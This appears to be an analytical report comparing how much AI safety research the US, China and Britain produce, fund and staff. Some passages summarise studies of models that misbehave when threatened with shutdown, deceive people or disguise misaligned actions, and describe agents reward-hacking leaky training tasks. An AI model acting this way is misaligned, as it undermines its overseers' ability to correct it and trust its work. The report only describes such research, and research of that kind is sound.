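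The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, is harder to explain. In its first release, ETO put the American share at 40% of about 30,000 articles, or about 12,000. A year later the worldwide total had risen by 15,000 and the American total by only about 1,500. If these figures reflected real growth in research, nearly all of it would have come from outside the United States. Yet China's share stayed the same, and Europe's slipped from 19% to 18%. Many of the additional articles probably had no country on record, and others may have come from fast-growing countries such as India.

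Some of the decline is real. Within the 2026 release, where ETO used one method throughout, American output grew more slowly than that of any other country in the top ten. French output, the next slowest, grew by 109%. But most of the difference between the 40% and 21% figures comes from changes in the database.

### China's lead in AI research as a whole

China leads in AI research overall. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that 26% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 had Chinese authors and 17% had American authors, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1.

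The United States still led among top-cited AI articles, by 36% to 31%, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research*, which covered the same years.

Other data also show China ahead in volume. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* uses OpenAlex and finds Chinese institutions on roughly twice as many AI papers as American ones in 2025. The American lead in influence looks narrow. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* reports that American papers still led in citations to AI papers in top journals in 2024, with 42.9% to China's 40.2%.

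Safety is a small part of AI research in both countries. In ETO's data for 2017 to 2021, as Semafor reported, it made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones. (Semafor also pointed out that ETO's parent organisation, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder that strongly supports AI safety work. A funder like that might welcome evidence that the field is neglected, but it has no obvious reason to want one country's share to look larger.)

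These percentages suggest that Chinese researchers have so far given safety a much lower priority than American researchers have. But China also has an enormous number of AI researchers who could move into the field. China published more AI articles overall, so it would have published more safety articles than the United States if safety had made up the same share of AI research in both countries. The American lead comes from a difference in priorities, which the Chinese government could change fairly quickly because it funds most of the country's universities.

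China has already caught up with the United States in at least one neighbouring field, research on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles and groups of AI systems that work together. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives China 19% of autonomy articles from 2019 to 2024 and the United States 18%. Chinese output in the field grew by 268% and American output by 28%. In AI for medicine, however, the United States still leads China by 21% to 15%.

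### What citations add

The United States has more top-cited safety articles than China mainly because it publishes more safety articles. It has 30% of the top-cited articles and China has 16%, a lead of 1.8 to 1, which is hardly different from its lead among all safety articles. Counting only top-cited articles is supposed to correct for quality, but the two countries have similar rates, with about 13.9% of American safety articles and 13.5% of Chinese ones in the top-cited group.

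The comparison looks different in average citations, which are 48 per American article and 36 per Chinese article. Some of this difference arises because Chinese articles tend to be newer and have had less time to collect citations. On the smooth-growth estimate, over half of China's articles came out in 2023 or 2024, compared with about 40% of America's. The top-cited measure avoids this problem because it compares each article only with others from the same year.

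Age probably doesn't explain all of it, because the most successful American articles are cited so heavily. Tsinghua has more top-cited safety articles than any other institution (145), and they make up a quarter of its safety articles, compared with a fifth at Carnegie Mellon. But Tsinghua's top-cited articles average 163 citations, while Carnegie Mellon's average 366 and Google's 540. Tsinghua produces good work more consistently, but the Americans produce more of the field's most influential papers. That gives the United States an advantage if control of AI depends on a few big ideas, although researchers everywhere can read those papers.

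A citation shows that another author found a paper worth mentioning, whether to build on it, list it in a survey of the field or refute it. CSET, ETO's parent centre, found that across AI research as a whole the United States led China in citations from abroad, which are harder to inflate. It attributed the lead to closer American ties with other leading producers. Even those citations don't show whether a method works on a frontier model, or whether a company has adopted it without saying so.

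### Papers missing from the count

China's count of 6,772 articles is a minimum because ETO omits safety research published only in Chinese. ETO's coverage of Chinese journals has also got worse because it, like many other organisations outside China, has lost access to some of them.

To match the American total for the six years, China would need about 5,000 more articles, an increase of about 75%. Chinese-language journals may not contain that many uncounted articles. The most ambitious Chinese AI researchers want to publish at the big international conferences, which are in English, so the uncounted articles probably include few of the best. But the gap for 2024 alone was only about 370 articles on the smooth-growth estimate. A few hundred safety papers in Chinese would close it, and given how much AI research China does, it would be surprising if it had produced fewer.

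The Emerging Technology Observatory warns against using its figures alone to say which countries are ahead. The warning may be overcautious for the six-year total, where the lead is 1.75 to 1, but it is about right for 2024, because the errors in that year's count are as large as the lead.

### When AI writes the papers

ETO's figures end in 2024, before AI could do much research on its own. AI tools may still have affected the figures a little by helping non-native English speakers publish in English. A Chinese group that would once have written for a local journal could appear in ETO's count without doing more research.

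Paper counts are a much less reliable measure from 2026 onwards, because AI agents can now run experiments and write up the results with little human help. A safety paper used to be decent evidence that a few trained people had spent months on a problem, which was a large part of the case for counting papers. Today a university with a big enough computing budget could publish hundreds of safety papers without training anybody, so there would be no extra researchers to call on if a model later did something alarming.

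Counting citations won't solve the problem of AI-written papers, because those papers cite other work too, and many of them together could push a country's older research up the rankings. ETO's classifier won't solve it either, because it sorts articles mainly by their titles and abstracts and wasn't designed to tell careful research from a convincing imitation.

Some AI-written safety research will be very good, and it will be unclear which country should get the credit. If a researcher in Singapore asks an American model to find a better way to monitor AI agents, and it does, ETO's rules would credit the resulting paper to Singapore.

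## Who leads in research on keeping control of advanced AI?

The United States is the most likely leader, because OpenAI, Anthropic and many of the non-profits that specialise in the problem are American. But nobody seems to have counted loss-of-control research by country. The published counts sort safety research by subject or by country, not both. Papers directly about loss of control are also so rare that a national share of them would mean very little.

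### What safety researchers write about

The most detailed recent breakdown by subject is the AI Safety Research Tracker, released in July 2026. It covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences, which accept only 20–30% of submitted papers. A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 from their titles and abstracts, using four classes: safety research on frontier models and misaligned behaviour, ethics and fairness, truthfulness and explainability, and general capabilities. The tracker's safety total includes only the first class, so it leaves out a lot of work that falls under ETO's broad definition.

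The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research. The share rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, with NeurIPS still to come). Three-quarters of the safety papers appeared in 2025 or 2026, after ETO's figures end, so ETO's national shares cover a period before most of this research existed.

The model then gave each safety paper one of 17 subjects:

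| Subject | Papers | What the researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Work out what happens inside a model |
| Alignment training | 457 | Train a model to behave as its developers intend |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Make a model withstand inputs designed to make it fail |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses |
| Safeguards | 199 | Build filters and refusals that prevent misuse |
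| Scalable oversight | 164 | Help people supervise AI whose work they can't easily check |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Test whether a model could, say, help someone build a weapon |
| Monitoring | 53 | Watch a model in use for signs of bad behaviour |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Study what goes wrong when AI systems interact |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Study whether models mislead people or hide their aims |
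| Agent foundations | 27 | Develop the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals |
| Policy and governance | 26 | Study rules and institutions for AI |
| Control | 9 | Limit the harm a model can do even if it works against its developers |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | Predict how AI will develop and plan for it |
| Model organisms | 5 | Build a model with a known flaw in order to study the flaw |
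| Biological risk | 3 | Study how AI could contribute to biological harm |
| AI welfare | 2 | Ask whether AI systems have interests that matter |

("Model organisms" takes its name from the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.)

### How much of it concerns loss of control?

The answer depends heavily on which subjects we include:

| Subjects included | Papers | Share of safety papers |
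|---|---|---|
| Scheming and deception, control, model organisms | 48 | 2% |
| The above, plus scalable oversight, monitoring and dangerous-capability evaluations | 320 | 14% |
| The above, plus alignment training | 777 | 33% |
| The above, plus interpretability | 1,434 | 62% |

The 2% figure is too low. Each paper is counted under only one subject, so a study that examines a model's internal workings to catch it lying may be listed under interpretability. But 62% is surely too high, because plenty of interpretability papers are about how a model stores facts or does arithmetic, and a lot of alignment training is meant to make chatbots more helpful or polite. The 14% figure is probably the most reasonable of the four, because most of the work in those six subjects is about how people could notice or stop a model's misbehavior.

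Another third of the safety papers are about robustness, red-teaming and safeguards. Most of this work deals with people who attack or misuse a model. The research is worth doing, but a model that refuses every request for help building a bomb could still resist being switched off.

A more exact figure would require judging each paper's relevance. The tracker's builders wanted to score papers for relevance to existential risk, but they found that language models were bad at this and that even people's judgements could be contradictory.

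Even after the tracker excludes fairness and explainability, perhaps only one in seven of the remaining safety papers is about keeping control of AI. A country could be far ahead in the rest and still be no better than others at controlling a model that starts working against its developers.

National shares also become less informative as the subject gets narrower. The three conferences accepted nine papers on control in almost eight years. If Americans had written five and Chinese researchers two, the United States would have a 56% share and a lead of 2.5 to 1, but a single productive group in Beijing could reverse that lead in a year.

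### The missing count by country

The tracker's published results list organisations but do not sort papers by country. Its builders searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and confirmed a connection in about 600. MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers in Berkeley and London, led the most papers (48). Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led 46, though a looser rule for organisations that aren't companies raised its count. Google DeepMind led 42.

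Even this short list is hard to turn into national totals. DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so the British share would depend heavily on which country got credit for DeepMind's work.

Companies do better if we count every paper with at least one of their researchers on it. DeepMind then has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The ranking is decent evidence that American and British institutions are strong in the field, but weak evidence about other countries, because its builders chose which organisations to look for. A laboratory in Shanghai could have written dozens of safety papers without appearing in it.

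Most of the growth now comes from outside the listed organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were connected to one of them or to a listed funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 were, and the origin of the other 84% is unknown.

This gap would be fairly easy to fill. Conference papers list their authors' institutions on the first page, and the tracker's data and code are public, so a researcher could add countries to the existing data. Until someone does, there seems to be no published figure to support a politician's claim that a country leads in research on controlling AI.

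The nearest substitute is a count of papers on "responsible AI", a broad field that usually includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026), Stanford's AI Index counted 812 Chinese papers and 394 American ones in 2025, a sharp reversal from 2024. Such a large swing in one year is a little suspicious. At ETO's growth rates, the two countries would have been roughly level in 2025, and some of the difference may come from which papers the index includes. Still, the figures are a good reason not to assume that an American lead from 2019 to 2024 has lasted.

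### Chinese papers on frontier AI

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, keeps a database of papers that is much closer to the subject of control. Its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, sets out the rules it used at the time. A paper qualified if Chinese authors had contributed substantially and it studied either large general-purpose models or AI models for scientific research. Concordia AI accepted preprints, which researchers post before formal publication, but excluded work on military AI and on protecting models from theft.

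The database covers a narrow range of models but a fairly broad range of subjects, including deepfake detection and watermarking (marking AI output so that people can recognise it). It also includes alignment work that has little to do with losing control of AI. For example, one Chinese test checks whether a model respects Chinese values such as harmony.

Concordia AI found an average of six Chinese AI safety papers a month for most of 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the six months to spring 2024. It released a new edition of its report on 14 July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the new edition's figures as about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

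The two recent figures each cover a single month, which can mislead because researchers rush to finish papers before conference deadlines. But the size of the database also points to rapid growth. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the newsletter, reports that the database has over 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025. The early averages account for about 130 of those. That leaves at least 570 for the following 19 months, or about 30 a month, twice the rate of early 2024.

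Concordia AI counted 11 key research groups in its 2024 report and 28 in its 2026 report. In 2024, a group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three papers in the database. If Concordia AI has kept that rule, some of the increase was inevitable, because more groups reach three papers when everyone is publishing more. Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, had authors on roughly one paper in ten, so the field doesn't depend on any one institution.

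Some of this work is plainly about loss of control. The same newsletter describes a study in which Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, a telephone company, gave ten frontier models tasks that the models could complete only by doing something harmful. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time, and one trigger was the prospect of being shut down. Better reasoning didn't make the models behave better, but it changed how they misbehaved, from deceiving people to breaking rules openly and justifying it.

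A team at Fudan University in Shanghai built a system that automatically generates test environments for AI agents. In its tests, weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised misaligned actions as legitimate behaviour. Shanghai AI Lab released a free monitoring system that flags agents' unsafe behaviour and traces its source. Researchers at Tianjin University built a system that detects incidents as an agent works, guides the agent through containing and repairing the damage, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. They reported success rates above 90% at each stage.

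These papers show that Chinese safety research covers more than censorship and chatbot politeness. But Concordia AI picked them as highlights, so we can't use them to estimate what proportion of Chinese research is similar.

China looked weakest in interpretability in 2024, partly because Concordia AI's 2024 report excluded papers on small models. Much interpretability research uses these models, which are easier to analyze. Readers who compare the report's figures with the tracker's, where interpretability is the largest subject, could easily think Chinese researchers had neglected the subject far more than they had.

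Some research groups are as hard to assign to a country as DeepMind is. The key "Chinese" groups in 2024 included Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia and a team at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The ByteDance researchers who did the safety work were in the United States.

### Why the counts don't fit together

None of the three sources gives a national share, and combining them does not produce a credible one. At 57 papers a month, China would produce about 680 a year, which is more than 90% of the 744 safety papers the tracker found worldwide in 2025.

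The calculation fails because the sources count different things:

| | ETO | The tracker | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the papers appeared | Journals, conferences and preprint sites | Three conferences | Preprints and published papers |
| Subject | Safety in a broad sense, including fairness and explainability | Frontier models and misalignment | Safety of frontier models, including deepfakes and watermarking |
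| Countries | All | Not sorted by country | China only |
| What makes a paper Chinese | Any author at a Chinese institution | – | A substantial contribution by Chinese authors |
| Period | 2019–2024 | 2019 to mid-2026 | From April 2023 |

(The entries for Concordia AI follow its 2024 rules.)

Concordia AI counts a preprint as soon as its authors post it, while the tracker counts the same paper only after it passes peer review at one of three conferences. That can take many months, and the conferences reject most submissions.

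Most of the Chinese articles in ETO's count are probably not about frontier models, judging by a rough comparison with Concordia AI's count. ETO's figures imply about 2,100 Chinese safety articles in 2024. Concordia AI was counting between 15 and 36 papers a month around then, or 180 to 430 a year. ETO's total is roughly 5 to 12 times as high, and a stricter rule about authorship is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

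The same may be true of most American articles, but nobody has made a comparable count for the United States. Concordia AI's figures can show that Chinese frontier safety research is growing quickly, but not whether it is catching up with American research, because the American total may be growing just as fast.

### Research that never becomes a paper

All three counts also miss some research because of where it is published. The tracker leaves out preprints, reports, blog posts and workshop papers, which are usually shorter or more preliminary papers for smaller meetings alongside a conference. Its builders think a large part of safety work appears in these formats. ETO and Concordia AI cover preprints but not blog posts.

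These gaps probably lower the American total most, and the British total second most. Anthropic publishes many of its interpretability results on its own website. American non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, and Britain's AI Security Institute, often publish reports and blog posts because their staff don't need journal articles to get promoted. Chinese safety researchers mostly work in universities, where careers depend heavily on publications.

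The same difference shows up in AI research generally. According to an index of AI papers described in Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), research in mainland China still relies on universities and public institutes, while companies are more widely involved in research in the United States.

This is a fair argument that the United States is further ahead in research on loss of control than paper counts suggest, because the organisations that publish informally are often the ones that specialise in it. But the difference would be hard to quantify. A blog post can report six months of experiments or an afternoon's speculation, so a count that included every post would mostly measure how often each country's researchers blog.

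Companies also do safety work that they don't publish in any form. They may keep a result secret because it would reveal how they train their models, help an attacker, or embarrass them. Often nobody has time to write it up.

Chinese companies publish very little about their safety testing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) covers a study by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 models had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to them, and only nine of those had the result available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The companies may have tested many of these models privately, so the study is better evidence of how much they disclose than of how careful they are.

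Those companies could be hiding only a limited amount of research, though, because they seem to have few people to do it. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that each of the main Chinese companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. At that rate, the nine developers in the SemiAnalysis study would have 45 to 90 in total. CMLKevin and Sun are seeking donations to address this shortage, which gives them a reason to make it look large. But they also run a safety community in China whose students often work at these companies, so they are better placed than most outsiders to guess.

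CMLKevin and Sun also give an example of safety work that would rarely lead to a paper. Developers train AI agents on thousands of practice tasks and reward them for high scores. If a task is badly built, an agent can score well by exploiting the mistake, which teaches it to cheat. Two-thirds of the practice tasks that the Chinese company Xiaomi released for one of its models had leaks in their records of code changes. Finding and fixing such faults could make a model much safer. But CMLKevin and Sun say Chinese companies assign too few people to this work, partly because project leaders want their senior researchers to work on capabilities.

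American companies presumably have far more unpublished safety research, and some of it may be better than anything in print. A government that had seen this work could reasonably take it into account in private. But it is weak support for a public claim, because any country can cite secret results. If an American official cites Anthropic's, a Chinese official can cite DeepSeek's, and outsiders can't tell which are better or whether they exist. Companies also have an incentive to mention only the private results that make them look good.

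A developer could get around this by letting independent experts examine its private evidence and publish their verdict, even if unfavourable. That could give the public a good reason to trust the developer's control of a particular model. This reason would rest on what the experts had seen, so it would be just as strong if the developer's country had published almost no research.

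## How much money and how many people does each country put into AI safety?

The British government has the largest known budget for a national AI safety institute, about eight times the American institute's. American companies and donors almost certainly spend more on AI safety than either government, though nobody publishes a total. Most of China's spending is hard to identify because it is part of university salaries and laboratory budgets that don't list safety separately.

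### Government institutes

The institutes' budgets are the best-documented part of the comparison:

| Institute | Latest known budget | Per year, in US dollars | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60m for 2026/27, before an increase announced in October 2026 | $80m | Testing, its own research, grants |
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | $11m for fiscal 2026 | $11m | Testing, standards |
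| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years from 2024 | $7m | Research, partly through grants |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50m from 2022 for the university centre that hosts it | Unclear | Research on trustworthy technology |

In October 2025 the British institute's parent department planned to give it £66 million for that financial year and £60 million for each of the next four (DSIT, 2025). The money was meant to maintain current operations, but the plan cut the annual budget by 9%, and inflation would reduce its value further.

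A year later the government changed its mind. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package of AI measures partly meant to protect the country from threats. The package included another £120 million ($161 million) for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute spends this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. If it gets all the money in one year, its budget will be £180 million that year and then return to £60 million.

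The AI Security Institute does research as well as testing models. Its website lists seven examples of research areas, three of which bear directly on loss of control: whether models behave as intended, how people can oversee models that don't, and whether models could copy themselves or evade control. The others include cyberattacks and AI's influence on people's views. The institute also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Computing power is one of the biggest costs in AI research, so this access gives the institute more resources than its budget alone would provide.

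The American body has been renamed twice, and its budget has changed less often. It was the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department.

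Sources disagree about the centre's budget. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research in fiscal 2026, and up to $10 million on the centre. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's budget at $11 million. IFP, an American think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million, perhaps because that figure includes money from other sources.

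The centre could soon get more money. The White House has asked Congress for $28 million for fiscal 2027, even though it wants to cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. A separate bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, which permits the spending but doesn't provide the money. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. IFP estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year, close to what Britain's institute already gets.

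More money would not necessarily mean more work on keeping control of AI. Gates and Szakal's summary of what the $28 million would pay for begins with faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors. It then lists testing for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and analysis of Chinese models. It doesn't mention loss of control, though some of that testing could produce evidence about it.

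According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and its officials now informally report to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the new arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money.

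Comparable figures for the other institutes are scarcer. Singapore's government gave its funding to a centre for digital trust at Nanyang Technological University before making that centre the AI safety institute. Japan's institute is part of a larger government technology agency, so its costs are hard to separate from the agency's. The European Union's AI Office has said that it employs more than 125 people, but only one of its units works on AI safety. Others enforce the AI Act or promote European AI, so counting the whole office would mix safety research with administration and industrial policy.

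### The Chinese state

China has no institute with a published budget to put in the table. Its nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of existing institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says CnAISDA's job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They say they have the government's support, and Carnegie finds this credible, but the exact relationship with the government is unclear.

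A coalition like this could have a tiny budget of its own even if its members spent a great deal on safety. Adding up its members' total spending would overstate the amount, since most of that money presumably has nothing to do with safety. The arrangement spares the government from choosing one institution over the others, but it leaves outsiders without a figure to compare with Britain's £60 million.

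Chinese safety research must still cost something. Most of the main research groups are at universities, and the state pays for most universities. If each of the roughly 2,130 Chinese safety articles estimated for 2024 took one person half a year, at $50,000 a year including overheads, the total would be about $53 million, or two-thirds of the British institute's annual budget. This is a rough guess, and the true figure could easily be half or double that.

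### Donors

Private donors matter more in AI safety than in most sciences. The AI Safety Research Tracker found 120 conference papers on safety that credited Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving. The next two funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals, half of what Britain's institute gets in a year.

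However, 120 papers is only about 5% of the total. The real contribution is larger, because Open Philanthropy also supports organisations such as the training programme MATS, and their researchers may not name it as a funder. But even if the true figure were three times as high, most safety papers at these conferences would have had no funding from the field's biggest donor. Academic salaries, government grants and company payrolls presumably paid for them.

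China has no donor like this. In *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, a 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino argues that weak philanthropy and a strong state force Chinese safety researchers to work within the system. According to EconoTimes, he describes independent researchers as having "basically no money" and few established full-time jobs. Companies that sell safety services can survive without donations only if customers pay. In China, those customers' most pressing problem is likely to be getting a product past the regulator, so the companies have little reason to study whether a future model might resist being shut down.

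Chinese people and companies do give money away. *Giving China*, an annual survey by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data, estimates that charities and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023. Of that, 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) went to scientific research. Nobody has worked out how much went to AI safety. If even 1% of the research donations did, the Chinese field would have received about $20 million, which is hard to reconcile with Corvino's description.

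Companies gave more than three-quarters of the 151 billion yuan, and individuals gave less than a quarter. A company that depends on the goodwill of officials is less free than a rich individual to fund a group whose findings might embarrass the government or another company.

The law makes independent funding harder too. Under China's Overseas NGO Law, a foreign non-profit can operate or fund activities in China only if it registers an office there or works through a Chinese partner on temporary projects that it reports to the authorities. If it uses a partner, the money must go through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately. For domestic giving, a 2023 amendment to the Charity Law added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party.

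None of this bans foreign support for Chinese safety research. An American foundation could probably fund a project at a Chinese university if the university and the authorities agreed. It would have much more trouble helping researchers start an independent organisation, which American donors have done in the United States.

### Companies

Company spending is probably the largest input, but there is almost no public information about it. Political Wire's *China's AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026) quotes a November 2026 New York Times report that Anthropic raised more than $80 billion while Chinese AI companies struggled to find the money to keep up. One-thousandth of that, $80 million, would match the British institute's budget for a year. Anthropic surely spends more than $80 million on safety, but how much more depends partly on what it counts as safety. For example,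 it could reasonably classify an experiment that makes its model both more reliable and more useful as either safety or product development.

Staff numbers are nearly as scarce as spending figures. The only figure for China is CMLKevin and Sun's estimate that each main company has 5 to 10 alignment staff. They also say that Chinese companies widely regard slower development as too costly, which may explain why the teams stay small. They propose to place their own staff inside the companies to find faults in the tasks used for training. If that works, some of the people who make Chinese models safer won't be employed by any developer.

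The small teams may soon grow. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in a Bloomberg opinion column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. A company with five alignment researchers can double its team in a few weeks by moving five engineers from other work, although they would take much longer to become good at alignment research.

American developers have larger teams, but they don't publish comparable headcounts. We would also need to know how much computing power each team gets, because ten researchers with thousands of chips can run experiments that a hundred without them can't. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people, but disbanded the team less than a year later. Counting that promise as spending would credit the United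 States with research that was never done.

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety worldwide in September 2025, up from about 400 three years earlier. Around 600 of the 1,100 did technical work, and the rest worked on subjects such as policy. He listed organisations that focus on AI safety and estimated the staff of each, so the total probably misses many university researchers, especially in China. Even allowing for those omissions and likely growth since then, the field is small compared with a single big technology company, which employs tens of thousands of engineers.

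### Wages and exchange rates

Even an accurate budget can mislead when we convert it into dollars. If the pound fell by 10% against the dollar, the British institute's budget would drop by $8 million, nearly the whole budget of the American centre, even if the institute had the same budget in pounds and kept all its staff.

An employer can hire more people with the same budget where wages are lower. Suppose a safety researcher costs $500,000 a year in San Francisco and $150,000 in Beijing. With $10 million, an employer could hire 20 people for a year in San Francisco or 66 in Beijing. Economists often adjust for local prices to account for such differences, which makes sense for salaries. It makes very little sense for computing power, because chips cost about the same everywhere, and American export controls can make the best ones more expensive in China. Adjusting a whole AI budget would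 therefore be a mistake, but few budgets list salaries and computing power separately.

Public bodies also struggle to match what developers pay, so a government with $10 million may not be able to hire the same people as a company with the same amount. Britain's institute still seems to have recruited fairly well, since its leaders include people who have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

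### "Safety" money that pays for something else

Britain's October announcement shows how a safety total can grow quickly when it includes other kinds of security. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds up funding for four security programmes. The cyber measures include £70 million for a centre that looks for vulnerabilities in computer systems and £60 million for a national "cyber shield". The government is also spending £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to protect against biological threats. These measures mostly protect people from hackers and diseases, so they would do little to help correct a model that ignored its developers. The £120 million for the AI Security Institute equals 29% of the £415 million total, and only part of it will go to research on loss of control.

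The institute's own grants vary in the same way. Its Challenge Fund has £5 million for grants of up to £200,000 each, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund covers preventing misuse and protecting critical systems, and is also meant to raise public confidence so that more businesses adopt AI. The institute's Alignment Project, which is over five times as large, pays for research on making AI behave as intended. An analyst measuring work on control would include the Alignment Project and leave out much of the Challenge Fund.

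In China, the main problem with counting AI safety work is that the count can include content control. To get onto the government's registry of AI services, a company must submit a security self-assessment of more than 100 pages, which covers where the training data came from and how the service performs on content safety tests. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that 748 services had registered by the end of 2025. A company could honestly describe all this work as AI safety, and some of it does protect users, but a model can pass a test on forbidden political topics and still deceive the people who run it.

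American companies also employ people to stop their models from producing offensive or illegal material. For a fair comparison, such employees should be counted as safety staff in both countries or in neither.

### Money that crosses borders

Papers with authors in several countries are hard to assign to one of them, and so is money with several owners. The Alignment Project is a British government programme with £27 million for research. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and several American companies. Canada's money goes through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. (Canada's institute also abbreviates its name to CAISI, so it is easy to confuse with the American centre.)

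According to the British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the total, and the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. If OpenAI's money pays for a project in Australia, we could credit the United States for providing the money, Britain for choosing the project or Australia for doing the work. If each country's analysts choose the rule that gives their own country the most credit, the same money will be counted three times.

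A government that wants to know which countries care about AI safety should count money by the country it comes from, while one that wants to know which countries could help in an emergency should count it by the country where the researchers are. Britain's total is higher by the second method. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in resources for the new biosecurity laboratory, twice what the British government is putting in. These resources may well include access to models and computing power as well as cash, so the figure may also depend on how the companies price their own products.

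### One comparison with three different winners

Counting people avoids the problem of exchange rates, but which country ranks first still depends on whom we count. The British institute has over 100 technical staff. If an employee of the American centre costs $250,000 a year, its $11 million would pay for at most 44. CMLKevin and Sun's estimate implies 45 to 90 alignment staff at nine leading Chinese developers, so we use 70. No published total exists for American developers, so the table assumes 300 and counts Google DeepMind as American. The last row assumes that each of the 748 registered Chinese services has two people working on content rules and paperwork.

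| Who counts | UK | US | China | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff of a government institute | 100 | 44 | None known | UK |
| The above, plus alignment staff at developers | 100 | 344 | 70 | US |
| The above, plus people who handle China's content registration | 100 | 344 | about 1,570 | China |

The assumptions could be quite wrong without changing which countries lead. The United States would still lead the second row even if its developers had only 60 alignment staff in total. China would still lead the third even if each registered service took up less than half of one person's time.

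The second row is the most relevant to control of advanced AI because it covers people who work on making models behave as intended or on testing whether they do. It is still far from perfect because it leaves out universities and non-profits, and the American figure is an assumption. Counting DeepMind's London staff in Britain's total would narrow the gap between Britain and the United States. The third row also compares countries unfairly because it includes content work only for China. Each of its figures can be defended, so someone who wanted to show China in first place could still publish it.

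### Do the inputs agree with the paper counts?

Britain ranks ahead of the United States in government budgets for AI safety but behind it in papers. The British institute gets about seven or eight times as much money as its American counterpart, while American institutions had authors on nearly five times as many safety articles as British ones from 2019 to 2024. The two rankings can differ because the institutes pay for only a small part of either country's research.

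For China, the two kinds of evidence are harder to reconcile. The country had authors on 12% of the world's safety articles in those years and was close behind the United States by 2024, yet it has little money set aside for safety. The most likely explanation is that university professors can take up AI safety without a new institute or a rich donor when their existing salaries, students and computers are enough. The $53 million estimate above allows for this, but it can't be used to confirm China's output independently because it is based on the number of papers.

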